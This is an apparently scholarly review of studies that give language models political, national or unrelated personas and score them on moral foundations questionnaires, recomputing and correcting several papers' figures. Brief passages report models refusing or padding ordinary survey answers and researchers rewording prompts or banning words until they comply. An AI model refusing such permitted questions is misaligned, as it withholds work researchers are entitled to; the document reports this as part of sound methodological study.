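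One of the liberal characters in the stories lives in Singapore and another in Vancouver, although the survey data describe Americans. Maria Elena Torres, a Catholic seamstress in rural New Mexico, is an example of a liberal in the main text and a conservative in the appendix. It is also unclear whether the prompt named the character's ideology, because the stories don't mention it but the research question describes models playing "both a specific political ideology and a specified persona".

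The human comparison group was 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives from the 2009 study. The results table gives the average difference between each pair of conditions, but the signs are unreliable. The differences between humans and default answers and between humans and life stories are all positive, while those between humans and labels are all negative. If the signs were right, labels would push models to one side of the human scores and life stories would push them to the other, on every foundation and for both ideologies.

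On purity, the models' default answers were 0.654 away from the human conservative mean, their answers under the conservative label were 0.490 away, and the two sets of answers were 0.164 apart. Since 0.654 minus 0.490 is 0.164, both sets must be on the same side of the human mean. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues write that the default answers were higher than the human ones, so the label answers must be higher too. The other differences in the table fit together in the same way, so their signs can also be restored. Below, a plus means that the models scored higher than the matching people.

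| Foundation | Default vs liberals | Liberal label | Liberal stories | Default vs conservatives | Conservative label | Conservative stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.29 | +0.73 | +0.80 | +0.56 |
| Fairness | +0.29 | +0.09 | −0.07 | +0.97 | +0.63 | +0.29 |
| Loyalty | +0.95 | +0.20 | −0.16 | +0.66 | +0.80 | +1.13 |
| Authority | +1.30 | −0.29 | −0.54 | +0.48 | +0.44 | +1.38 |
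| Purity | +1.70 | +0.03 | −0.15 | +0.65 | +0.49 | +1.38 |
| Average size of error | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

Political labels produced the scores closest to people's, but nearly all of the improvement was for liberals. The label "liberal" cut the average error from 0.88 to 0.16, while "conservative" cut it only from 0.70 to 0.63 and gave scores that were too high on every foundation, including care and fairness. Conservative life stories produced larger errors than the default.

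### Which differences the personas exaggerate

The same figures can be used to test directly for caricature. The table below shows how much higher conservatives score than liberals, first among human respondents and then among the models' personas.

| Foundation | People | Labels | Life stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.55 | +0.03 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | −0.67 | −0.14 | −0.32 |
| Loyalty | +0.29 | +0.89 | +1.58 |
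| Authority | +0.82 | +1.55 | +2.74 |
| Purity | +1.04 | +1.50 | +2.57 |

Political labels exaggerate the real difference between liberals and conservatives on loyalty, authority and purity, and demographic life stories exaggerate it much more. Both understate the difference on care and fairness. The models gave care about the same rating whether they were labeled liberal or conservative, but real liberals rate it more than half a point higher than real conservatives do.

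Some of this is hard to see from the individualizing-binding gap alone. The liberals' gap is 1.33 larger than the conservatives' among the people and 1.37 larger among the labelled models. These figures are close only because the labelled models' overly large difference on the binding foundations makes up for the missing difference on care and fairness. With life stories, the difference in the gap is 2.60, about twice the human one.

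Smith-Vaniz and colleagues highlight two results for the conservative life stories: an effect size of 2.30 on purity and 2.64 on authority. The effect size $d$ is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the answers:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

where $s$ combines the spread of the two groups. It shows how large a difference is relative to how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.8 is already large. If two groups had the same bell-shaped spread, a $d$ of 2.30 would put the average member of one above about 99% of the other.

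That reading overstates the result here, because $d$ also grows when the spread shrinks. Scores from the conservative life stories were 1.13 points too high on loyalty and 1.38 too high on both purity and authority. These errors are similar in size, but $d$ is only 0.89 for loyalty and much larger for the other two. Dividing each difference by its $d$ gives a spread of about 1.27 for loyalty, 0.60 for purity and 0.52 for authority. The models playing small-town conservatives therefore gave nearly uniform answers on purity and authority, which accounts for much of the huge effect size. This uniformity is also a kind of stereotyping, since real conservatives disagree about these statements.

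The reported significance tests are not useful here. The table marks every difference as significant at p < .001, even a difference of 0.027 ($d$ = 0.025) between human liberals and liberal-label answers on purity. With 1,174 human liberals, a $d$ that small gives a test statistic below 0.9, however many model answers there were, but p < .001 requires about 3.3. The paper's text describes several of the same differences as not significant, which is more believable.

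The paper is also inconsistent about the rating scale. It describes ratings from 1 to 6, as in the human study, but the prompt it prints asks for ratings from 0 to 5. It doesn't specify whether the models' ratings were raised by a point before the comparison. If not, the models' scores should be a full point higher relative to people's than the table shows. This would change every comparison with humans, but not the differences between personas or those between liberals and conservatives in the second table.

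### Default answers that look conservative

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues also found that the models' default answers resembled their answers under the conservative label. The conservative label changed scores by at most 0.34 points from the default on any foundation, while the liberal label lowered authority by 1.59 and purity by 1.67. They take this as a sign that the models' basic ideological reasoning is similar to their conception of conservative ideology.

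A simpler explanation is that the models agreed with most statements by default, since their answers were higher than those of both liberals and conservatives on all five foundations. Conservatives endorse all five foundations, so a model that agrees with most statements has little to change when prompted to be conservative but a lot to change when prompted to be liberal. The result also depends on the setup, as GPT-4o Mini had a clearly liberal gap of 1.71 when Costa and colleagues gave it the whole MFQ-30, including the relevance items.

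The researchers drafted the paper's prompts several times before the main experiment. Claude at first refused to answer or added explanations, so they tightened the instructions until it complied. They judged drafts partly by whether the answers were ideologically coherent. This is risky in a study of stereotyping because real people's answers are often incoherent, so selecting prompts for coherence may favour caricature.

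The life stories also need a better comparison group. Twelve of the 14 conservative characters have a church or a religious family, and all 14 liberal characters are secular. The purity statements concern matters such as chastity and the sanctity of life, so churchgoers should score high on them whatever their politics. The conservative characters are also mostly rural, middle-aged and short of money, while the 2009 sample consisted of internet volunteers with a median age of 32. A rural Protestant waitress of 55 may well rate purity higher than the average conservative in that sample. In the study, the stories produced scores far above those of conservative volunteers, but showing that the models misrepresent people like the characters would require giving the questionnaire to such people.

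### Predicting how Republicans and Democrats answer

In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) studied stereotypes without role-play. They asked models to predict how relevant "the Republicans" or "the Democrats" would find each MFQ consideration, and how far they would agree with each statement. They compared the predictions with the answers of 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats from an existing dataset of 919 people who had completed the questionnaire.

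This tests what a model predicts about a group, which may differ from how it answers as a member of the group. It resembles the 2012 experiment in which Americans filled in the MFQ as a typical liberal or conservative would and exaggerated the differences between the two groups.

The study measures exaggeration with a number called $\gamma$. In rearranged form, the definition is

$$P_R = H_R + \gamma\,(H_R - H_D)$$

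where $P_R$ is the model's prediction for Republicans, and $H_R$ and $H_D$ are the real averages for Republicans and Democrats. If $\gamma$ is 0, the prediction is exactly right. If it is 1, the model overshoots the real Republicans by as much as the entire real difference between the parties. A negative $\gamma$ means that the prediction is too close to the Democrats.

| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Average |
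|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | −0.55 | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.13 | −0.27 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.22 | 0.09 | −0.16 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Pro | −0.04 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.49 | −0.40 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | −0.44 | −0.49 | 2.14 | 1.25 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

A positive figure for care or fairness means that the model portrayed Republicans as caring less about it than they do. Two other models had averages of −0.33 (Llama 3 8B) and 0.90 (Qwen2.5 72B).

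All four models in the table exaggerated how much Republicans value loyalty, GPT-4 by twice the real difference between the parties. They showed little or no exaggeration on care, and three of the four slightly understated Republicans' concern with purity. Like davinci-002, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro underestimated how much conservatives value fairness.

Llama 2's average $\gamma$ of 0.02 suggests almost no caricature, but $\gamma$ only evaluates the prediction for Republicans. The paper gives both $\gamma$ and the predictions, from which the real averages can be calculated. On authority, for example, real Republicans scored about 4.3 and real Democrats about 3.6 on the 1-to-6 scale. Llama 2 predicted 4.2 and 3.1, so it was nearly right about Republicans but underestimated how much Democrats value authority. It predicted a difference of 1.1 between the parties, when the real one was about 0.6.

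The pattern is similar on care and fairness. The real difference between Democrats and Republicans was about 0.4 on care and about 0.5 on fairness, compared with 0.95 and 1.2 for Llama 2. On both, Llama 2's Republicans scored close to real Republicans, but its Democrats scored far higher than real Democrats. The care comparison is slightly inexact because the printed prompts replace the item on emotional suffering with a fairness item.

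The study finds that the models caricature the parties by exaggerating the differences between them, and that conservatives are not always the ones they distort.

This dataset has no matching human predictions about the MFQ, so the study can't show whether models exaggerate moral differences more than people do. That comparison is possible for ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey in which people give their own position and say where they would place each party. The average $\gamma$ was 0.44 for human respondents and between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models. Part of that exaggeration may be legitimate, since a party's platform can be more extreme than its voters. The survey data also span decades, so the averages may understate how far apart the parties are now.

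Jeoung and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the exaggeration: warning the model about stereotypes, asking for reasons, and showing the model its first answer and asking for a revision. They measured the exaggeration with $\kappa$, which is high when a model strongly associates a party with an answer that few of its members give. On the MFQ, asking for a revision reduced GPT-4's $\kappa$ from 157 to 18, compared with 23 for the human data. But Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B started at about 20, and some of the interventions raised their $\kappa$ slightly. A low $\kappa$ also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model that gave identical answers for both parties would have a low $\kappa$ but be wrong about both.

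### Why conservative personas miss

A later dataset shows no sign that the real political difference on authority has grown to anything like the 2.7 points of the life stories. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues compared their models with people surveyed for a 2009 study, and one proposed reason for the mismatch is that American politics has changed since. If real conservatives had moved as far as the personas, a later sample should show much larger differences between the two sides. In the dataset Jeoung and colleagues used, which comes from a 2019 publication, Republicans and Democrats differ by about 0.4 on care, 0.5 on fairness, 0.5 on loyalty, 0.6 on authority and 1.0 on purity. Conservatives and liberals in the 2009 data differ by about 0.6, 0.7, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0. The comparison is imperfect because party and ideology are not the same thing, and only one of the studies used relevance items.

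Stereotypes in the training text are another possible explanation, as Abdulhai and colleagues proposed. Jeoung and colleagues describe how this could work using the representativeness heuristic from psychology, in which people overestimate how common a trait is in a group if it is much more common there than elsewhere. For example, people associate red hair with the Irish because about 10% of people of Irish descent have it, compared with under 2% of the world's population. In the election survey, the most common Republican answer on defence spending was 4 out of 7, while the answer that most distinguished Republicans from Democrats was 6. GPT-3.5 placed Republicans two points too high on that question. On the liberal-conservative scale, where 6 was both the most common and the most distinctive answer, it placed them only 0.9 points too high. This pattern fits the heuristic, though two questions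 are thin evidence.

None of these researchers examined the training text. The explanation also predicts caricatures of both sides, as in the 2012 experiment with people, so on its own it doesn't explain why liberal personas come out better than conservative ones.

Münker blames post-training, which he suggests may favour progressive views. In his data, the distance between the conservative persona and the website conservatives rose from 0.35 for Llama 2 70B to 1.36 for the newer Llama 3 70B, and from 0.18 for Gemma 7B to 0.97 for the later Gemma 2 27B. It was large for both generations of Qwen, at 1.20 and 1.19. Newer models generally go through more post-training, but they also follow instructions more closely, which may make them overshoot further when told "you are conservative".

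The evidence from GPT-3 is mixed as well. Abdulhai and colleagues report that davinci-003, which they believe OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning on human feedback, was further from human populations than davinci-002. But in their own figures, davinci-003 was closer to five of the nine human groups, further from three and equally far from one. Davinci-002 had also failed to match real conservatives without that kind of training, so reinforcement learning can't be the whole cause.

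The most direct test would compare the same model before and after post-training. Jeoung and colleagues did this for Llama 2 70B, but only on the election survey. The two versions gave the same answer about 40% of the time. Where they differed, the version without post-training tended to exaggerate less, which the researchers take as a sign that post-training may increase stereotyping. But some of that version's answers were wrong in the other direction. On government aid to Black Americans, it placed Republicans at 1.0, the most supportive point on the scale, while the real Republican average was 5.1 and the post-trained version answered 4.0.

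Faults in method explain some of the mismatch. The scale errors, the unmatched life stories and a general tendency to agree with statements could each account for part of it. The liberal label offsets this tendency on the binding foundations because it gives the model a reason to reject statements about authority and purity. The conservative label gives it no such reason, so the scores stay too high. This fits the label results of Smith-Vaniz and colleagues, where the conservative persona scored between 0.4 and 0.8 too high on all five foundations.

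A general tendency to agree can't explain the effects of the conservative life stories, which raised authority and purity scores well above an already high default while lowering care and fairness. It also can't explain why davinci-002's fairness score fell when the model was told to be conservative. In both cases the scores moved toward the stereotype, so caricature is the better description.

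## National personas and the language of the prompt

Critics of political personas usually say that they exaggerate differences between groups. Researchers who assign models a nationality have mostly complained that the models understate real differences, giving much the same answers whether they are told to respond as a Belgian or a Nigerian. Other researchers translate the questionnaire instead of assigning a persona, which also changes the scores.

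### Nineteen countries and six models

In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave the MFQ-2 to six open-weight models under 19 national personas. He took a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: Llama from the United States, Mistral from Europe and Qwen from China. The persona named only a country of origin, so that the models would have to rely on what they already associated with that country. Each model answered the questionnaire 50 times per country at its default settings, and Münker compared the results with human data from the same countries.

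To see whether the country made any difference, he ran an analysis of variance on each of the 36 items. It compares the spread between countries with the spread among repeated answers for the same country:

$$F = \frac{n\,s_b^2}{s_w^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs per country (50), $s_b^2$ is the variance of the 19 country averages and $s_w^2$ is the variance of the runs within a country. If the persona has no effect, $F$ is around 1. With 19 countries and 50 runs each, an $F$ above about 1.6 is significant at the usual 5% level.

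| Model | Items where the country changed the answers (of 36) | Items with no test result | Average distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33 | 0 | 1.14 |
| Mistral 123B | 32 | 0 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 0 | 1.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 13 | 2.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 1 | 3.49 |

Münker concludes that the models "systematically homogenize moral diversity", citing a predominance of non-significant results, but in his own table 143 of the 202 tests that gave a result were significant. Mistral 7B produced 33 of the 59 non-significant results. It does seem to ignore the country, since two significant items out of 36 is about what chance alone would produce. But Llama 3.1 8B, which he describes as failing to differentiate in most cases, differentiated on 21 of 36 items.

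The 13 missing results for Llama 3.3 70B include all six care items. Münker attributes them in the text to answers that hardly varied, but in the table caption to too few valid answers. If the model gave the same rating to every care question for all 19 countries, that would be the clearest flattening in the study, but if its answers were unusable, the missing results are not evidence for or against flattening.

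### Testing for flattening

A significant result doesn't rule out flattening. Suppose a model gives 50 answers for each of 19 countries, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each country and only 0.1 between the country averages. Then $F$ is 50 × 0.01 / 0.09, or about 5.6, which is far past the threshold. The result would be significant even if the real national averages were five times as far apart as the model's.

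A model flattens national differences on a foundation if the standard deviation of its 19 country averages is well below that of the 19 human averages. Münker shows this comparison only as a plot, and only for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama's country averages are close together on loyalty and authority, where people in different countries differ a lot. Mistral's are more spread out but offset from the human ones, and much of that spread is probably noise, since its answers passed almost no significance tests. He did not plot the three models that responded to the country on 32 or more items.

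The evidence for flattening is reasonable for Llama 3.1 8B, but Mistral 7B is better described as not responding to the persona at all. It is unclear whether flattening occurs in the two Qwen models and Mistral 123B.

### A distance that is too large

The last column of the table comes from distances that can't be what Münker calls them, the mean absolute differences between the models' and people's responses. Two averages on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4, but seven of his 114 distances are larger, up to 4.79 for Mistral 7B answering as an Egyptian.

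Two other formulas could produce such values. He may have added up the differences on the six foundations instead of averaging them, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with five, or he may have averaged the squared differences, the measure described in his political study. The formula affects how closely the models appear to match people. Qwen 2.5 7B has a distance of 0.358 from Belgians. If that is a sum, the model was off by an average of 0.06 points per foundation. If it is a mean square, the model was typically off by 0.6 points. A short national label seems unlikely to bring a small model within 0.06 points of a country's averages, so averaging squares is the better guess, though it remains uncertain. A smaller figure means a closer match under either formula, so the ranking of the models is still usable.

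The distances don't support another of Münker's conclusions, that the models represent Western countries better. The average distance is 1.57 for the five European countries and 1.42 for the five African ones. South Africa has the smallest distance of all 19, and Ireland has one of the four largest.

Japan has the largest distance in five of the six models, which Münker takes as a sign that models have trouble with East Asian morality, but it has the smallest distance in Mistral 7B. Egypt has the smallest distance in Llama 3.1 8B and the largest in Mistral 7B. A simple explanation is that each model keeps its usual level of agreement whatever the persona, so its answers are closer to those of populations that rate statements about as highly. Münker reports no distances for the no-persona condition, so it's unclear from his table whether telling a model that it was Japanese brought its answers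 any closer to those of Japanese people.

The paper also has some smaller errors. Its methods section lists fairness and liberty among the six foundations of the MFQ-2 instead of equality and proportionality. The results tables use the right names, so the mistake doesn't affect the scores. The limitations paragraph describes a comparison with Western and South Korean populations, which fits his political study, not this one.

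### "You are from China"

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied the persona and the prompt language separately in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. They tested ten American models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, and ten Chinese ones, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. The system prompt contained "You are from China", "You are from the USA" or no nationality, followed by an instruction to reply only with a number from 1 to 5. Each version came in English and in Chinese, and each model answered the MFQ-2 20 times in each of the six conditions. The human data came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants in the study that introduced the MFQ-2.

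Their measure avoids the problem of habitual agreement. They rescaled each respondent's 36 ratings to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then computed the cosine similarity between a person's ratings and a model's. After that rescaling, cosine similarity is the same thing as an ordinary correlation:

$$r = \frac{1}{36}\sum_{i=1}^{36} z_i^{\text{person}}\, z_i^{\text{model}}$$

What counts is which statements a model puts above others.

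All 20 models resembled Americans more than Chinese people when they were given no persona and each group was compared with the models' answers in its own language. The difference in similarity was about .175, and it was as large for Chinese models as for American ones.

National personas and the language of the prompt both moved the models slightly in the expected direction. The models' similarity to a participant was .017 higher when the language of the prompt matched the participant's nationality and .014 higher when the persona matched it. Both figures are averages over the Chinese and American participants. If the effect was the same size in both groups, replacing the American persona with the Chinese one raised the models' similarity to Chinese participants by .014 and lowered their similarity to Americans by the same amount. Each change is at most a tenth of the .175 gap.

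Personas and prompt languages had a larger effect when they matched the model's own country. Haslett and colleagues report a coefficient of about .021 for a matching persona when the model came from the same country, and about .008 when it didn't. For a matching language, the coefficients were about .025 and .009. So a Chinese persona in a Chinese model is the most favourable case for this kind of prompt, but most of the gap remains even then.

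Removing the care items shrank the gap by .056, or about a third, while removing the loyalty or authority items widened it. American participants and the models both gave care their highest ratings, but Chinese participants rated it about average. The researchers suggest that training models to be harmless raises their care ratings wherever the company is based, which is plausible, but they could not test it. Other possible causes they mention are English-heavy training text and some Chinese companies training on the output of American models.

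Giving the models a nationality also reduced refusals in the other half of the study, which used 19 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and moral attitudes. Without a nationality, five of the 20 models refused some questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable, in all 20 attempts. When the models were given a nationality, the researchers had to leave out only three of them.

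### Translating the questionnaire

A persona effect is the difference between the answers a model gives under two personas when everything else, including the language, stays the same. A language effect is the difference between its answers in two languages when both prompts have the same persona line or neither has one. Haslett and colleagues could estimate both effects because they crossed personas with languages.

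The effects also probably have different causes. A national persona prompt tells the model to portray a group, so the answers depend on what the model associates with that group. Translating the questionnaire may instead make the model draw on training text written by people with different values, which is the explanation that interests researchers of culture. But translation also changes the exact meaning of the items and the strength of the answer labels ("fairly well" has no perfect equivalent in Japanese), and many models handle some languages worse than others.

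Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, varied only the language of the prompt and assigned no persona. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo answered the MFQ-2 100 times in each of eight languages. The items came from the official translations, while Aksoy translated the instructions by machine and had native speakers check them.

The scores differed greatly between languages. GPT-3.5's authority score was 2.43 in Spanish and 4.49 in Russian, and Llama's care score was 3.03 in Spanish and 5.00 in French. Many of these differences affect all the foundations at once, so they also appear in the average of the six scores.

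| Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral NeMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| French | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Spanish | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Russian | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Arabic | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Farsi | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Japanese | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Chinese | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The effect of the prompt's language differs between models, whereas it should be broadly similar if a language carried its speakers' values into the answers. Arabic lowers the average score by about a point from English in GPT-3.5 and Mistral NeMo but hardly changes it in GPT-4o mini. In three of the four models, all six foundations score lower in Spanish than in English, including equality and proportionality, which people tend to trade off against each other. A drop in all six looks more like an effect of the translated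 labels or instructions than a reflection of the moral values of Spanish speakers.

The instructions may have contributed. To stop models from refusing or explaining, Aksoy banned a list of words, including "cannot", "however" and "important", and told the models not to include any negative sentences about the subject of the prompt. One of the five permitted answers was "Does not describe me at all". A model that followed the ban on negative sentences literally would avoid that answer and agree more, and it might follow the ban more literally in one language than in another.

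Aksoy also grouped the languages into Western (English, French, Spanish and Russian) and non-Western, and reports higher purity scores in the Western group. Haslett and colleagues find this odd, because other research associates Western answers with low purity, and they take it as a sign that translating a prompt doesn't give a model the values of that language's speakers. For GPT-4o mini, though, the comparison table appears to swap the two groups' averages. It gives 3.47 for Western languages and 3.21 for the others, but the scores for the individual languages average 3.21 in the Western group and 3.47 in the other, and the sign of the test statistic agrees with the individual scores. In the other three models, purity is higher in the Western languages, as reported, but so is every other foundation except equality in GPT-3.5, so the result is weak evidence about purity in particular.

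In an appendix to *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), Farid, Lin and colleagues gave the original questionnaire to models in six languages and averaged the scores over several wordings of the prompt. Chinese prompts produced fairly high and even scores on all five foundations, and Hindi prompts produced a distinct rise in purity. In Aksoy's data, by contrast, Chinese gave Llama its lowest average of all eight languages and GPT-4o mini its second lowest. The two studies used different versions of the questionnaire and mostly different models, so both results could be right, but Chinese-language scores that depend this much on the set-up are hard to connect to the moral views of Chinese speakers.

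Farid and colleagues treat questionnaire answers as a side check because earlier work found that models' replies to psychological questionnaires can be unreliable. They add that the figure and the descriptions come from an earlier set of languages, and that Arabic and Russian still have to be redone. Their description of the Russian and Arabic profiles therefore deserves no weight yet.

They also avoid treating a language as a stand-in for a culture, and Münker's list of countries shows why. Five of his 19 countries are Spanish-speaking (Mexico, Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Peru) and four are Arabic-speaking (Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates). A persona can name the country a model should resemble, but a Spanish prompt alone doesn't indicate which of the five is meant. Aksoy also counts Spanish as Western, although none of the five is in Europe.

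### What a national average says about one person

All of these comparisons use national samples, and a model that doesn't match the Chinese average may still answer like an individual Chinese person. Haslett and colleagues treated the average ratings of the Chinese participants as a single respondent and compared them with individuals' ratings. On the MFQ-2, the Chinese average was slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people.

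If people in one country agree with each other less about which statements matter most, any set of answers, even their own average, will correlate poorly with most of them. This may explain part of the models' resemblance to Americans, who could be easier to resemble. It can't explain all of it, because each of the 20 models leaned towards the Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did.

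The Norwegian sample that Andersen and Dichas used gives an idea of how much individuals vary. On the care scale the average is 26.7 out of 36 with a standard deviation of 4.2, which is 0.70 points per item. The standard deviation for fairness is 0.63. Roughly a third of Norwegians are therefore more than 0.7 points from the Norwegian average on care. Now imagine a country whose average is half a point higher, with the same spread. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a random person from there scores above a random Norwegian is

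$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{0.70\,\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.69$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Nationality beats a coin toss, but it gets the order wrong in almost a third of pairs. A persona that reproduced the national average perfectly would still be off by about 0.7 points, typically, for any particular citizen.

National averages can show that a model portrays Nigerians and Belgians as too similar, or that its care ratings are too high for China. Because these averages describe groups, they can't show that a model answers wrongly for a particular Nigerian.

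Münker's 50 runs per country, which he calls a synthetic population, are closer to one respondent asked 50 times, because each country's runs repeat one prompt. In Aksoy's data, the standard deviation of GPT-4o mini's care score over 100 runs was at most 0.18 in every language, and Llama gave exactly 5.00 every time in French. Even allowing for the different scales, these scores vary far less than the Norwegians' do. A model could match all 19 national averages and still understate the differences between people within each country.

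Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, built personas from personal traits instead of a country. They took ten variables from the World Values Survey, such as religiosity, trust in others and national pride, and had a model write one persona for each of the 93,312 combinations. Models then answered the MFQ-2 and other survey questions in character. The study placed the personas on a standard map of cultural values, with one axis from traditional to secular and the other from survival to self-expression. Real countries cluster near the centre of this map, and the personas covered a far wider area. With no persona, the model was towards the secular, self-expressive corner.

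The wide spread comes partly from the design. Every combination of traits appears once, however rare it is among people, so the results show how far a model's scores can move, not how scores are distributed in a real population. The researchers also had the model choose a plausible country for each persona. Although the traits were evenly spread, it mostly chose countries in North America and Europe, most often the United States.

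## One hundred unrelated personas: separating persona effects from noise

Researchers who give a model a conservative or Chinese persona choose it because they expect it to come with particular moral views. Costa and colleagues instead used 100 personas that mostly have nothing to do with morality, such as a fan of a mobile game and a researcher who studies moose. They also repeated every question to compare how much a model's answers vary between personas with how much they vary when the same persona gets the same question again.

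In the May 2026 version of their paper, they tested 15 models from six families: Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Llama. Each model answered 30 items ten times under each of 100 personas, which took 30,000 requests per model and 450,000 in total, all at a temperature of 0.1. Costa and Vicente (2026) reused the procedure in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* and state that they sent no system prompt, so the persona description was in the user's message.

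### The hundred descriptions

The personas come from a very large collection that Tao Ge and colleagues built to generate training data. Most are a single sentence about a job, a hobby or a place. They include a senior tour guide who specializes in Himalayan flora, a fifth-grade teacher who runs a cooking club, an elderly Italian man who distrusts modern banking, and an iOS developer who "loathes excessive typecasting". One describes a real economist by his university posts.

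Some descriptions give only part of a relationship with someone the model is told nothing about. One describes a science writer who relies on "the geologist's knowledge", and another an apparently jobless "fellow annoyed spouse" who swaps stories about partners' obsessions. No description calls its character liberal or conservative. Only two characters are openly religious: a family member who wants to share their faith and a pastor who disagrees with a neighbouring preacher. Professors, researchers and other professionals are common.

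The 100 personas are not a sample of any population, and any measure of how far they move a model's answers depends on which personas were chosen. A hundred political activists would probably spread the answers more widely, and a hundred professors less widely. The experiment also has no human comparison group, such as MFQ answers from real Himalayan tour guides, so the results can show how much a model's answers change with the persona but not whether the changes are accurate.

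### How susceptibility and robustness work

Let $\mu_{pq}$ be the average rating a model gives to question $q$ as persona $p$, and let $\sigma_{pq}$ be the standard deviation of its ten ratings. Moral robustness (R) comes from averaging those standard deviations over all personas and questions, then taking the reciprocal:

$$\bar{\sigma} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|Q|}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\sigma_{pq}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{\bar{\sigma}}$$

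Here $|P|$ is the number of personas and $|Q|$ the number of questions. A high R means that a model repeats itself closely.

Moral susceptibility (S) uses the averages instead. For each question, $\tau_q$ is the standard deviation of the persona averages around their common mean $\bar{\mu}_q$, and S is the mean of $\tau_q$ over the questions:

$$\tau_q = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p}(\mu_{pq}-\bar{\mu}_q)^2}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\tau_q$$

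Suppose there are two personas, two questions and four repeats, with these invented ratings.

| Persona | Children should learn respect for authority | Whether someone suffered |
|---|---|---|
| Traditionalist | 4, 4, 4, 4 (mean 4, deviation 0) | 4, 4, 4, 5 (mean 4.25, deviation 0.5) |
| Statistician | 2, 2, 2, 2 (mean 2, deviation 0) | 4, 4, 4, 3 (mean 3.75, deviation 0.5) |

The four standard deviations average 0.25, so R is 4. On the authority question, the persona means of 4 and 2 each lie 1 point from their midpoint, so $\tau$ is 1. On the suffering question, the means each lie 0.25 points from their midpoint, so $\tau$ is 0.25. S is the average of the two $\tau$ values, 0.625.

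On the suffering question, both personas usually answer 4, and their averages differ only because each has one stray reply. S includes this difference, so it would be above zero even for a model that ignored the persona descriptions. With ten repeats and a typical repeat deviation of 0.3, chance alone would give an S of about 0.3/√10, or 0.1.

S also doesn't show which personas score higher. It would be the same if the statistician gave the 4s on authority and the traditionalist gave the 2s. And it doesn't distinguish a persona with different moral priorities from one that rates everything a point lower.

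### The results in rating points

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest R, about 108, which means an average repeat deviation of 1/108, or 0.009 points. Because ratings are whole numbers, the smallest nonzero deviation for a single question is 0.32, which occurs when nine replies out of ten agree and the tenth is one point off. Sonnet's average would result if about 90 of its 3,000 combinations of persona and question had one such reply and the replies in the rest were identical.

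At the other end, R is about 3.3 for Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and DeepSeek V3, which means their repeated answers deviate by 0.3 points on average. That is close to the deviation when one reply in every set of ten differs from the rest by one point.

S varies much less, from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Grok 4 Fast is second highest at 0.92, and the other 13 models are at 0.83 or below. An S of 0.66 means a persona's average rating on a question is typically 0.66 points from the average across all personas. If the persona averages follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen personas differ on average by about 0.75 points on a question in GPT-4o Mini and about 1.2 in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

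According to the paper's introduction, Grok 4 Fast is the least robust model and Llama 4 Scout is the least susceptible. In the paper's results, however, DeepSeek V3 is the least robust (R of 3.27) and GPT-4o Mini is the least susceptible, although the differences at the bottom of both rankings are small.

The smallest S of any model (0.66) is more than twice the largest average repeat deviation (0.31). So in all 15 models, changing the persona changes the answers more than asking the same persona again does. This also holds within single foundations. The table converts the R values for authority and purity into repeat deviations, so all the figures are in points on the 0-to-5 scale.

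| Model | Authority: repeat deviation | Authority: S | Purity: repeat deviation | Purity: S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
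| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.13 | 1.18 | 0.15 | 1.41 |
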